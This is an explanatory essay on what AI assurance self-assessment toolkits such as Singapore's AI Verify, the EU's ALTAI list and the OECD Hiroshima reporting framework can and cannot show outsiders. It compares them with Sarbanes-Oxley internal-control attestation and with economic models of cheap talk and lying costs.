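# What checklist self-assessment toolkits catch and miss in AI assurance

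## Self-assessment, attestation and what assurance means

A self-assessment toolkit is a set of questions, sometimes with software tests, that an organisation uses to assess its own artificial intelligence (AI) system against stated principles such as fairness, safety and transparency. Governments, standards bodies and foundations publish these toolkits. Companies and public agencies that build or use AI fill them in, and may then show the results to customers, regulators, insurers or the public. These audiences mostly want to know how the AI behaves. A completed toolkit may show them this, or only that somebody wrote down a process.

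High-level AI principles came before self-assessment toolkits, which map each principle to items that a person can answer. Singapore's AI Verify is one such toolkit. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) cites a count of at least 63 public-private initiatives that had issued such principles, along with the criticism that the principles are vague and hold nobody to account. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) notes that the risk framework from the US standards agency NIST, the international management standard ISO/IEC 42001 and the various algorithmic impact assessments all exist mainly for organisations to govern themselves. Outsiders who read the completed paperwork are therefore often reading documents written for internal use.

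Toolkits contain two kinds of item. Process checks record whether someone took a step and documented it, such as consulting the people affected or getting a manager's approval for the release. Behaviour tests measure what the system does when given inputs or tasks, and produce a result, such as the share of test questions it answered wrongly. Behaviour is especially hard to measure for general-purpose AI, meaning a model, such as a large language model, that people can put to many uses. The developer has not listed all of these uses in advance, so nobody can write a test for every one.

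### The parts of an assurance claim

Assurance is justified confidence, given to someone outside the work, that a claim about a system or organisation is true. It requires both good reasons to believe the claim and a way to pass those reasons on to people outside the work, such as customers.

Accountants have defined the roles in assurance in the most detail, in *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). It covers checks on anything other than past financial information, from greenhouse gas statements to hiring procedures. It requires at least three parties: a responsible party, who answers for the thing being examined; a practitioner, usually an accountant, who checks it; and intended users, who rely on the result. The responsible party can be one of the users but not the only one, and the practitioner cannot be a user.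 Users can be inside the organisation. *The five elements*, a guide from the English and Welsh accountancy institute (ICAEW), describes assurance that management gives to the board of the same company, and a toolkit could serve that purpose well while being of little use to a customer.

Besides the parties, an assurance engagement needs a subject matter, criteria to measure it against, enough evidence of good enough quality, and a written report. The criteria are the hardest of these for a principle-based toolkit to supply. The IAASB says they should be relevant, complete, neutral, understandable and reliable, where "reliable" means that different practitioners applying them in similar circumstances should reach reasonably consistent answers. Vague descriptions of expectations do not qualify, so "The system treats people fairly" fails. "The system's error rate for women is within two percentage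 points of its error rate for men on this data set" might pass, although someone would still have to show that the data set resembles the people the system will be used on. More checking does not fix unsuitable criteria, which are as unsuitable for a light examination as for a thorough one.

That last step, from data set to real people, needs an argument, which is easy to leave out. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) treats justified confidence as a structure of claims, evidence and an argument that connects them, and warns that claims and evidence without a sound argument "create the appearance of assurance". A form with one box for the answer and another for the supporting document has no obvious place for the argument. The scope of the claim matters too. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) defines assurance as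 grounds for sufficient confidence that a system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks "while operating within its defined scope". Defining that scope is a large part of the difficulty in assuring a general-purpose model.

Assurance also comes in different levels. Under the IAASB's rules, a practitioner who gives reasonable assurance has reduced the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and states a positive opinion. Limited assurance involves less work and leads to a weaker conclusion, roughly that nothing came to the practitioner's attention to suggest the claim was materially wrong. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose similar levels for the developers of the most capable AI models. At the lowest level, outside auditors spend perhaps a few weeks querying a model and take the company's statements largely at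 face value. They could catch a glaring mismatch between the company's policies and its documents, but not one between its documents and what its staff do. At the next level, they stay for months, rerun a sample of the company's tests and interview staff about how decisions are made in practice.

### One chatbot, several kinds of check

Suppose a hospital puts a chatbot on its website to answer patients' questions about their medicines. The chatbot runs on another company's large language model. The hospital's one safety rule is that before any update goes live, a pharmacist reads 100 sample answers and blocks the update if any of them could hurt a patient.

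The rule is an internal control, a procedure meant to prevent or detect errors. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the American law on company accounts, these are errors in financial reporting. Design effectiveness is whether a control would work if people followed it. This rule might not, because if one answer in a thousand is dangerous, a pharmacist who reads 100 will see no dangerous answer about nine times in ten, and the update will go live. Operating effectiveness is whether people actually followed the control and it worked. If the hospital released twelve updates last year but the log shows only nine reviews, the control failed in operation, even if its design was good.

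Both are facts about the hospital's process. A claim about the chatbot's behaviour would be something like "fewer than one answer in ten thousand is dangerous", and supporting it requires asking the chatbot a great many questions and grading the replies. Process and behaviour are easy to confuse here because the control includes a small test of behaviour. But the toolkit item "Does a clinician review answers before release?" records only whether the review took place. The hospital can truthfully answer yes whether the pharmacist found no dangerous answers or a dozen. It can also answer yes if the pharmacist scrolled through all 100 in four minutes and signed the log. That would be box-ticking, which means completing the required steps and records without doing the inquiry they are meant to prompt. For this reason, Raji and colleagues advise checklist writers to avoid yes/no questions and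 to ask engineers to describe how they assessed a risk.

Assessments also differ in who does the checking. In a self-assessment, the chatbot team answers the toolkit's questions. In an internal audit, the hospital's own audit department, whose staff did not work on the chatbot, goes through the logs and reports to the board. Raji and colleagues argue for internal audit of AI because employees can see training data and intermediate versions of a model that a company would keep from outsiders as trade secrets. But employees are less independent than outside auditors can be. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, class internal audits as a form of self-assessment, along with reviews by hired outsiders who lack robust safeguards against conflicts of interest. That seems right from a patient's point of view, because the patient cannot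 tell whether the audit department is scrupulous.

Attestation is a formal opinion by an independent party on a claim that someone else has made. Here an outside firm would examine the hospital's statement about its pharmacist reviews and say whether it is free of material error. The IAASB contrasts this with a direct engagement, in which the outside firm does the measuring itself. Lam and colleagues make a similar distinction for AI and see merits in both approaches. Direct testing guards better against rubber-stamping, while an auditor who only verifies the company's evidence can judge the quality of the tests more impartially because they didn't run them.

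An attestation makes a claim more credible but does not change what is claimed. The outside firm can confirm every one of the pharmacist's reviews, and the patient will still not know how often the chatbot gives dangerous advice. Concluding that the chatbot behaves well because the hospital follows a good process requires assuming that good processes produce good systems. Kim and colleagues' assurance framework examines both process and outcomes, but they say it does not try to establish a causal link between the two. They rely on the widely accepted premise that design and governance shape what a system later does. The premise is plausible, but how strong the link is, and whether it holds when an organisation reports on its own process, are empirical questions.

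The meaning of "audit" varies across fields, which makes an AI company's claim to have had one hard to interpret. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, separates technology-oriented audits, which assess a system's outputs for different inputs, from process-oriented audits, which assess the provider's governance and quality management. Kim and colleagues use "audit" only for examining outcomes and "assurance" for examining outcomes and process together. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, however, an auditor's examination of internal controls is an audit of process.

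### The Sarbanes-Oxley Act

That act has produced the longest record of organisations reporting on their own controls, some with an outside check and some without. It followed a run of accounting scandals that began in 2001. Enron, an energy trader, had used partnerships to keep debts off its balance sheet, and WorldCom, a telephone company, had recorded running costs as investments. Both went bankrupt. According to GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a review by the US Government Accountability Office, failures of this kind hurt thousands of shareholders and employees, and Congress passed the act in 2002 to make company disclosures more accurate.

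Section 404(a) requires a public company's management to state in each annual report that it is responsible for adequate internal control over financial reporting, and to assess whether that control was effective at the end of the financial year. This is a self-assessment that management files with a regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Section 404(b) requires the company's independent auditor to attest to and report on management's assessment.

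PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the governing audit standard, requires the auditor to express an opinion on the controls themselves, not just read management's paperwork, and to use the same recognised control framework as management. The auditor starts from the financial statements, asks what could go wrong in each significant account, and works down to the controls that should stop it. Company staff may supply some evidence, but the auditor should not use the work of anyone with low objectivity, however competent. PCAOB's *AS 2201 ARM Amendment* requires the auditor's report to state that the work included testing the controls' design and operating effectiveness.

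A material weakness is a failing in a company's controls serious enough that a significant error in the accounts might not be prevented or caught in time. If there is even one, neither management nor the auditor may call the controls effective. The accounts may still be correct, as the PCAOB notes. If an error did get through and the company has already published the figures, it must correct them, which is called a restatement.

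The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee auditors. The PCAOB is a private non-profit body whose rules, standards and budget need the SEC's approval. According to GAO, it registers the firms that audit public companies, inspects them, sets the standards they work to, and investigates and disciplines those that break the rules. An attestation under Section 404(b) is therefore subject to a second check, by people whom the audited company does not pay for an opinion. Bramwell (2026), in *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*, reported in November that the SEC had given final clearance to the board's quality control standard, which is due to take effect on 15 December 2026. AI has no equivalent body, and Brundage and colleagues recommend that policymakers create one modelled on the PCAOB.

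### Which companies are exempt

Every public company must make the Section 404(a) assessment. Many need not have an auditor attest to it, and these are the exempt companies. The dividing lines depend mainly on public float, the market value of the shares that outside investors hold, and on revenue. GAO gives them as of June 2025:

| Type of company | Public float | Annual revenue | Management's assessment, 404(a) | Auditor's attestation, 404(b) |
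|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-accelerated filer | Under $75 million | Any | Required | Exempt |
| Non-accelerated filer | $75 million to under $700 million | Under $100 million | Required | Exempt |
| Accelerated filer | $75 million to under $700 million | $100 million or more | Required | Required |
| Large accelerated filer | $700 million or more | Any | Required | Required |
| Emerging growth company | No set limit | Under $1.235 billion | Required | Exempt for up to five years |

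These thresholds have changed several times. Companies with a float of $75 million or more have needed the attestation since 2004. The SEC kept postponing the requirement for smaller companies until 2010, when Congress permanently exempted them in the Dodd-Frank Act. According to GAO's *Internal Controls* (2013), this applied to about 5,500 companies, or 61 per cent of all public companies at the time. The JOBS Act of 2012 added the exemption for emerging growth companies, which must meet other conditions besides the revenue limit. The SEC had firms such as young biotechnology companies in mind when it added the revenue test in 2020, because their shares can be worth a great deal years before they sell anything. The exemption may soon grow again. According to the law professor Georgiev (2026), an SEC proposal of May 2026 would let about 81 per cent of the domestic companies analysed go without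 the attestation.

This patchwork is useful for studying self-assessment. Thousands of companies complete the same self-assessment under the same law, but only some of them face an outside check on it. The thresholds separate fairly similar companies into those that are checked and those that aren't, and rule changes have moved companies between the two groups. Errors can also come to light later. When a company restates its accounts, researchers can check whether management admitted to a weakness in the earlier control report. They can then estimate a detection rate, the share of existing failings that an assessment reports. If 100 companies had failing controls and 30 of them reported it, the detection rate was 30 per cent. Researchers seldom get comparable later evidence to check a completed AI toolkit against.

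Even within financial reporting, the comparison needs some care. Exempt companies are smaller or younger than the rest, so they may make more errors for reasons unrelated to attestation, and some of them buy an attestation voluntarily, presumably not at random. An independent auditor still examines exempt companies' financial statements, which are the output of the reporting process, and Section 404(b) adds an examination of the process itself. A hospital that fills in a toolkit about its chatbot may have had neither kind of examination. Also, a company restates its accounts only after somebody finds an error. A company with few restatements may keep good accounts, or it may have nobody looking hard enough for errors, and an auditor who tests the controls is one of the people who might look.

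## What the toolkits ask, item by item

What an outsider can learn from a completed toolkit depends first on what its items require, which anyone can check by reading them. Singapore's AI Verify suits a close reading because it describes the acceptable evidence for every item and covers generative AI (systems, such as chatbots, that produce text or images). The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, launched it in 2022 with the country's data protection commission. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit that IMDA set up, now publishes it. The current text is the *AI Verify Testing Framework*, which the Foundation and IMDA extended to generative AI in May 2025.

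### How an AI Verify item works

The framework has 11 principles: transparency, explainability, reproducibility, safety, security, robustness, fairness, data governance, accountability, human agency and oversight, and inclusive growth and well-being. Each principle has several outcomes that the organisation should achieve. Each outcome has one or more processes, which are steps towards it, and each process has a box describing the evidence the organisation should hold. The user ticks "Yes", "No" or "N/A" for each process and adds an explanation "if necessary". A "Yes" means the organisation took the step and has paperwork as evidence. Outside auditors may use the framework to check a client's answers, but it does not require an outside audit.

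Safety item 4.1.1 is one of the most demanding. The owner of a generative AI system must choose benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and prepare prompts that might draw out harmful or false answers. The owner then runs the benchmarks and a red-teaming exercise, in which people try to make the system misbehave. The accepted evidence is "Documented testing results from use of testing tools such as Project Moonshot", the Foundation's software for testing language models. This tests how the system actually behaves, but the organisation's own people, such as the product manager or the risk team, decide whether the scores are "acceptable for the use case". As with the pharmacist's reviews at the hospital, a "Yes" is truthful however many dangerous answers the test produced.

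Robustness item 6.1.1 covers how well a system performs when its inputs are altered. For a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into fixed categories, the developer measures accuracy on test data, adds noise to the data and measures again. For a generative system, the developer runs a benchmark and repeats it with typos, synonyms or altered punctuation in the prompts. A large drop suggests that the system will be unreliable with real users, who make typos. The organisation must have the results on file, but the item sets no limit on the drop, so a fall in accuracy from 94 to 60 per cent meets it just as a fall from 94 to 93 does.

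Human oversight item 10.3.1 requires the organisation to define the role of the human in controlling the system. Its examples are a human in the loop, who approves the system's decisions, a human over the loop, who supervises and can step in, and "human-out-the-loop", where the system acts alone. The evidence is a document containing the definition, such as a procedure manual, perhaps with rules for escalating high-risk cases to management, and no measurement is needed. A company can therefore satisfy the item by documenting that nobody oversees its system, and the tick alone does not show which role it chose. The document still has some value, because somebody had to make the decision and a reader can object to it.

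A few items do mention a limit. Under reproducibility item 3.6.1, the owner gives the model the same input several times and checks whether the outputs fall within "the accepted limits of the AI system owner". The owner sets those limits, and the evidence box calls for proof of the assessment but not for the limits or the outputs. Under fairness item 7.9.1, the organisation monitors "threshold violations" and sets the threshold itself.

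### Sorting the 112 items

The 2025 document contains 112 items, of which 104 apply to generative AI. A reader can sort them by what the evidence has to show. For each item, read the description in the evidence box, go through these questions in order, and stop at the first "yes":

1. Does it give a value that a result must reach? Then a result meets a bar.
2. Does it ask, even as an example, for test results or performance figures from the AI system? Then a result is reported.
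3. Does it ask for proof that someone tested, checked or monitored the system's outputs? Then a test was run.
4. Does it mainly ask for proof that someone did something else, such as sending a notice, keeping a log, training staff or assessing a risk? Then a step was done.
5. Failing all of these, it asks for a policy, plan, procedure, assigned role or committee. Then a policy exists.

| What the evidence has to show | All items | Items for generative AI | Item numbers |
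|---|---|---|---|
| A result meets a bar | 0 | 0 | None |
| A result is reported | 11 | 9 | 1.1.6, 2.1.1, 3.8.1, 4.1.1, 4.9.2, 6.1.1, 6.2.1, 6.7.1, 7.1.1, 7.2.1, 8.3.2 |
| A test was run | 11 | 9 | 3.6.1, 3.10.1, 3.12.1, 4.5.1, 5.9.1, 5.11.1, 6.7.2, 7.3.1, 7.4.1, 7.9.1, 7.10.1 |
| A step was done | 62 | 59 | All the others |
| A policy exists | 28 | 27 | 1.1.1, 1.3.1, 1.4.1, 1.5.1, 1.6.1, 4.4.1, 4.5.2, 4.8.1, 4.10.1, 4.10.2, 5.8.1, 5.13.1, 6.5.1, 7.5.1, 7.8.1, 9.1.1, 9.3.1, 9.4.1, 9.5.1 to 9.5.4, 9.8.1, 10.1.1, 10.2.1, 10.3.1, 10.4.1, 10.5.1 |

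Of the 112 items, 90 (80 per cent) are process checks that involve no test of the system. About one in ten calls for a result, and none specifies how good the result has to be. The items that involve tests are mostly under safety, robustness, fairness and reproducibility. None of the 25 items on accountability and human oversight involves a test, although it is possible to test whether human reviewers catch planted errors.

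Another reader might classify some items differently. Many evidence boxes list both a policy and a step, so choosing between the two takes judgement. The rule is also generous about what counts as a reported result. Item 1.1.6 counts because it covers communication with stakeholders that includes accuracy and red-teaming results "where applicable", and item 3.8.1 counts because the records of a model's development include the performance of the candidate models. A stricter reader could keep only the five items that the framework marks as technical testing (2.1.1, 4.1.1, 6.1.1, 7.1.1 and 7.2.1), of which three apply to generative AI. The top row is zero on any reading. The framework's labels for types of evidence are a poor guide, because 22 items carry the label "Internal documentation of physical testing", including one on keeping a backup server. The interactive checklist on the AI Verify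 Foundation's website also differs from the document. Its counters add up to 106 checks, with six under inclusive growth where the document has two.

The counts do not measure how informative each item is. A patient could learn more about the chatbot from one careful benchmark under item 4.1.1 than from all 59 steps that apply to it. Some process checks also serve purposes that a test before release cannot. Under item 3.4.1, the organisation is expected to log every input and output and keep the logs for a reasonable time. Without them, an investigator would struggle to reconstruct what a chatbot had told a patient.

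Even for the 11 items in the second row, the completed checklist may not show an outsider the result, because the form has a tick and an optional explanation, and the scores can stay in the organisation's files. *AI Verify*, an explainer from the privacy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, describes the summary report that the original software produced. The report helped developers interpret the technical test results, but for process checks it listed whether the specified documents were present. A customer who receives such a report should therefore read the technical test results first, and ask for them if they are missing.

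### Why the software could test classifiers but not chatbots

The name AI Verify covers both the checklist and software that runs technical tests. An early leaflet, the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit*, says the software can test only models that sort things into two or more categories and models that predict a number. It also states that the software "Cannot test generative AI/LLMs" (large language models). IMDA's *About artificial intelligence (AI)* adds that the tests worked on most tabular and image data sets.

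The restriction follows from how the tests work. Suppose a bank has a model that predicts which borrowers will repay, and a file of 1,000 past loans with their outcomes. The software can compare each prediction with what happened and compute an error rate. It tests fairness by comparing the error rates of the groups the bank wants to protect, such as men and women. It tests robustness by altering the inputs and checking whether the predictions stay reliable. It tests explainability by estimating how much each column in the file, such as income or age, contributed to a prediction. The Future of Privacy Forum lists the open-source packages that IMDA bundled for these tests, including Fairlearn for fairness and SHAP for explainability.

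The software cannot test a chatbot's answer to a question about blood thinners in this way. A good answer can be worded in many ways, and a mostly correct one can still omit the one warning that matters. A person or another model has to grade each reply before an error rate can be computed, and a conversation has no fixed columns whose influence the software could estimate. Timing also mattered. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that IMDA released AI Verify before the surge of interest in generative AI.

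Singapore has since built separate tools for language models. According to the AI Verify Foundation's news page, these began with sandboxes and Project Moonshot, which lets developers test language model applications before and after release. The AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library* also offers a Starter Kit from IMDA with guidance on testing these applications for five risks: made-up or inaccurate answers, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leaks, and prompts written to defeat safeguards. A newer programme accredits outside firms as competent to test AI. It does not accredit the systems they test, but it gives customers some reason to trust a result that the developer did not produce. Singapore has also proposed an international standard for benchmarking and red-teaming generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation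 efforts* says the standard should make results easier to reproduce and compare. Nearly all of this new work concerns behaviour tests, which suggests that the people who run AI Verify also see a gap there.

### Why there is no pass mark

When Singapore launched AI Verify, its Ministry of Communications and Information said that the toolkit does not "define ethical standards" (*Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency*, 2022). It was meant to validate what developers claim about their own systems, and the ministry warned that the toolkit could not guarantee that a tested system was safe or free from bias. Self-testing was meant to respect companies' commercial needs while giving them a common basis for declaring results. The Future of Privacy Forum adds that self-testing keeps a company's data and models on its own computers, so the company does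 not give away secrets by accident.

The original plan did include pass marks. The Future of Privacy Forum describes thresholds as one component of the 2022 framework, to be filled in where a regulator, industry association or standards body had set a recognised value. IMDA left them out of the first version because AI, its uses and the methods for testing it were changing quickly, but it intended to collect and develop thresholds for particular contexts later. The law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners writes in *Singapore launches AI Verify to promote transparency and invites organisations to pilot* that one of the pilot's aims was to start collating industry consensus on acceptable performance. The 2025 framework had principles, outcomes, processes and evidence, but still no thresholds.

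The technical argument against a universal pass mark is a good one. A wrong answer from a film recommender might waste someone's evening, while a wrong answer from the hospital's chatbot could put a patient in intensive care, so no single error rate would suit both. That argument still allows a pass mark for chatbots that answer questions about medicines, or a rule that owners must publish the limit they chose and the score they got. Policy probably played a part too. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, Singapore preferred a light touch because it did not want to stifle investment and expected larger countries to set the rules. Without a pass mark, a user of AI Verify can fail only by its own standards. In the terms of the accounting rules on assurance, the owner supplies both the criteria and the claim, so an outsider has to find out the criteria before the claim is of much use.

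### Europe's assessment list

The European Union's checklist is older and looser. A group of 52 experts appointed by the European Commission wrote the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI) between 2018 and 2020, before chatbots built on large language models were in wide use. It consists of questions under seven requirements, which largely overlap with Singapore's principles. The technical robustness and safety requirement, for instance, covers resilience to attack, fallback plans, accuracy, reliability and reproducibility.

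The questions in *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, by the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, are meant to help an organisation understand the risks of its system, involve the people concerned, and find out whether suitable solutions or processes "are already in place" or still need to be. In the five-way sorting, that purpose belongs mostly with policies and steps. An organisation that takes the accuracy questions seriously will presumably run tests, but the stated goals do not include publishing the results or reaching a score. Organisations may also pick the elements that suit their system and add their own, which is sensible for a team trying to improve its product but means that an outsider comparing two completed lists may not find the same questions in both.

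After a pilot in 2019, the experts fixed some of the faults that make a checklist hard to rely on. They shortened the list, removed overlaps, separated legal obligations from recommendations, and cut back on adjectives that were open to interpretation. The IAASB's criteria rule out such vague wording. Clearer wording makes answers more consistent, but answers to questions about procedures still don't describe behaviour.

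### The Hiroshima reporting framework

In 2023, as part of the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7 governments agreed a voluntary code of conduct for companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. They asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) to find a way to monitor it. The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, which went live in February 2025, is a questionnaire with 39 lettered questions, some with several parts, in seven sections. All but one of the questions leave room for a free-text answer, in line with Raji and colleagues' advice to avoid yes/no questions.

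There are no evidence boxes, so the sorting has to go by the questions themselves:

- No question sets a bar, and none asks the company to state a test result.
- Two questions, 3(a) and 3(b), ask whether the company publishes evaluation results elsewhere, or how it shares them.
- Four questions, 1(c), 1(e), 2(b) and 2(c), ask about testing: how the company does it, whether it uses metrics and with what caveats, how tests inform its actions, and when they take place in secure environments.
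- The other 33 ask about policies, practices, research and spending, including support for digital literacy and the UN's development goals.

Question 3(a) is the most useful of these to an outsider. In it, the company lists the documents it makes public, including the results of safety evaluations and red-teaming, so a reader can look them up or see that there are none.

The published answers are mostly descriptions of practice. *How are AI developers managing risks?* (OECD, 2025), the OECD's analysis of the first round, covers 20 organisations, though the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page now gives a total of 25 reports for that round. The summary of the analysis says that many organisations are developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate risks, such as adversarial testing and AI tools that help people understand how a model behaves. This finding is about what companies report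 doing and doesn't show how their models scored. The reports are also hard to compare. In *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, Hersey (2025) noted wide variation between them and attributed part of it to the unstructured form.

Anthropic answered the question about how it tests its models by directing readers to a section of the Transparency Hub on its website, and the question about incident reports with "Yes". Pointing to a fuller document is reasonable, and readers may learn more from it than from a paragraph in a form. But the substance of the answer is then outside the questionnaire, in a format that the company chose and can revise.

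The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* states that its staff "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". They confirm that an organisation is based in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work. Companies declare that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge, but no independent party attests to this. The OECD can remove a company from its list if someone finds that the company gave inaccurate information or acted out of line with its report, but the page describes no procedure for finding that out. The page also states that a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance, though readers of a company's press release may never see this caveat.

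The second version, which OECD (2026) launched in May, has a simpler structure and separate questions for companies that develop models, build applications on them or deploy them. More than 50 organisations had pledged to complete it by then, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI and a preparatory school. Tailoring the questions to each role should make answers easier to compare within each group. It also brings in organisations like the hospital, which run a model they did not build and may know little about how it works.

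### What a crosswalk establishes

A company that sells in several countries faces several of these frameworks. A crosswalk, a table that matches the items of one framework to those of another, is meant to spare it from repeating the work. The AI Verify Foundation cites lower costs for industry as a reason to make crosswalks. The UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024), written after a trial of the Hiroshima questionnaire that year, lists mapping existing frameworks as a way to prevent duplicate reporting.

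The crosswalk that NIST (2025) published with IMDA links NIST's suggested actions for generative AI to items in AI Verify. Apart from a short introduction, it consists of code numbers. For example, it lists the NIST action MS-2.3-002 next to "Safety 4.1.1" without noting how closely the two agree. The table matches nine NIST actions to Safety 4.1.1, the item on benchmarks and red-teaming. A hospital that ran one small benchmark and ticked "Yes" for that item would have a match for all nine, and a reader of the table could not tell which of them it had carried out. The table includes none of AI Verify's 12 reproducibility items and only one of its nine items on human oversight.

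Crosswalks go out of date as well. NIST (2023), an earlier crosswalk, matches NIST's general framework to AI Verify items. Two of those items, Reproducibility 3.14.1 and Organisational Considerations 12.1, don't exist in the 2025 document. The crosswalk also cites Safety 4.1.1, which is now a behaviour test but was a process check at the time, when AI Verify assessed safety only through process checks. A company that quotes a match needs to say which editions it used.

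A match in the table means that its compilers thought two items dealt with the same subject, and it helps a compliance team find documents it can reuse. The items may still differ in how demanding they are and in what evidence would satisfy them, and a match doesn't show that any company has done either. The OECD warns on its page for the Hiroshima reports that taking part does not amount to compliance with other frameworks or equivalence to them.

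The AI Verify Foundation makes a stronger claim about its crosswalk to the management standard ISO/IEC 42001, which matches the standard's controls to AI Verify's process checks. The Foundation says companies can use AI Verify to "practically demonstrate alignment" with the standard at modest cost. Alignment here means that a company's own ticks correspond to the standard's headings, whereas an outside body certifying the company would examine the management system itself. The standard also concerns procedure, and MLCommons' *AILuminate Global Assurance* (2026) points out that it contains no empirical metrics for showing that a model's risks are acceptable. MLCommons has an interest in saying so, because it runs a benchmarking programme that offers to fill that gap, but the same gap appears in the top row of the sorting table above. The Foundation has also mapped AI Verify to the Hiroshima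 code of conduct. A company could therefore complete one set of process checks, cite it as alignment with ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework, and reuse it in a report to the OECD without running any additional tests on its model.

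## Theories of why a self-report informs or misleads

Suppose the hospital's chatbot gives dangerous advice about children's doses, and the hospital completes a toolkit that shows no problem. This can happen in three ways:

- The item does not exist. The toolkit has no question about children.
- Somebody answers the item wrongly. The toolkit asks whether the team tested the chatbot on children's doses, and the team ticks "Yes" although nobody did.
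- The answer is right but does not bear on the outcome. The team did run the test, with tidy questions from a textbook, while real parents type half-sentences in the middle of the night.

A missing checklist item needs a longer or better list, a wrong answer needs somebody to check it, and an irrelevant answer needs a different item. An outside firm that only verifies a client's answers will catch the wrong ones but not the other two problems. An auditor under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act starts from the accounts and so may also notice that a control is missing. A checklist for general-purpose AI will almost certainly lack items it needs, because the uses are open-ended.

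Theories of self-reporting differ over which of these failures to expect, and over whether a completed form is any use despite them.

### Finding gaps by filling in the form

One argument for self-assessment is that it can help a team even if no outsider reads the results. Working through a form makes the team check for things it might have forgotten, such as whether anybody keeps a chatbot's logs, and the team can then fix any gaps it finds. Mökander lists a similar idea among the foundations of AI auditing, namely that proactive work on a system's design exposes risks before they cause harm. The argument for self-assessment assumes that the team didn't already know about the gaps, checks properly, and has the time and authority to fix them.

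The best reply is that a form can also stop people from looking for problems. Safety audits in industry can turn into box-ticking, and Mökander cites a warning from that field that the resulting false sense of security makes accidents more likely. A team that has ticked "Yes" to 104 items may feel it has dealt with safety.

Even if the form helps the team, an outsider may learn little from it. If teams fix their gaps before handing in the form, every answer will be "Yes", and a customer cannot tell a team that fixed ten faults from one that never looked for any. A list of what the team changed while completing the form would be more informative.

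### Cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it does not directly make the sender better or worse off. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, use the example of a job applicant, Sally, to show when such a message is believable. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low. The employer, Rayco, thinks the two are equally likely and has a demanding job that suits high ability and an undemanding job that suits low ability. If a low-ability Sally would hate the demanding job (worth 0 to her, against 1 for the other), she admits that her ability is low, and Rayco can believe whatever Sally tells it. Now suppose the demanding job pays better and is worth 2 to Sally whatever her ability. She then claims high ability whether or not she has it, so her claim tells Rayco nothing. Rayco still thinks high and low ability are equally likely and offers her the undemanding job, so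 a high-ability Sally loses out too.

A team that fills in a toolkit for its own board may have reason to answer truthfully, at least if it wants the board's help with its problems. A vendor that uses the same toolkit in a sales pitch has less reason to, because it wants the contract whether or not its chatbot is safe.

Most real conflicts of interest are partial. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that the sender then reports only a rough category, and that the reader can expect to learn more when the two sides' preferences are closer. Suppose a chatbot's true safety score lies between 0 and 100, the customer thinks every score equally likely, and the vendor always wants the customer to believe the score is 5 points higher than it is. Exact figures are useless because vendors would add 5, customers would subtract 5, and vendors would then add 10. Rough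 categories can still be informative. In the textbook version of the model, each side's loss is the square of the distance between what the customer believes and what that side wants the customer to believe. The most informative outcome then has three categories, with boundaries at about 13 and 47. A customer who hears "middle" assumes 30, the midpoint of that category, and one who hears "top" assumes 73. A vendor with a score of 40 would like the customer to believe 45. Since 30 is closer to 45 than 73 is, the vendor truthfully says "middle".

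The top category covers more than half of the scale, so the best answer is also the vaguest. If the vendor wants to exaggerate by 25 points or more, the vendor's answer conveys no information. The model also complicates the advice to replace yes/no questions with free text, because extra detail helps an outsider only if the outsider can check some of it.

The strongest objection to the model is that people are more honest than it assumes. Farrell and Rabin concede that people seem to lie less, and to question each other less, than game theory predicts. They cite an experiment in which bargainers who could talk did better than the theoretical maximum for purely self-interested players. In their account, listeners start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" But the honesty of individuals in a laboratory may not carry over to a form that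 has gone through a company's product, legal and sales departments.

### Penalties for false statements

A signed statement is different if somebody can punish the signatory for lying. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, adds to Crawford and Sobel's model a cost that rises at an increasing rate with the size of the lie. The cost might come from random checks with fines, the effort of faking evidence, or a dislike of lying.

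In the outcomes that Kartik studies, nearly all senders still exaggerate. Readers expect this and discount what they read, so a sender who told the truth would seem worse than they are. Senders with poor results exaggerate by predictable amounts, so readers can still tell them apart. Near the top of the scale, there is too little room to keep exaggerating this way, so senders with good and very good results all give the highest answers. Heavier penalties reduce both the number of senders who do this and the amount of exaggeration.

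If this is right, an admission of failure is very informative and a clean report much less so. Under the theory, a signature's value also depends on the expected penalty for lying, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. The SEC can punish a false Section 404(a) report, whereas the stated sanction for an inaccurate Hiroshima report is removal from a list.

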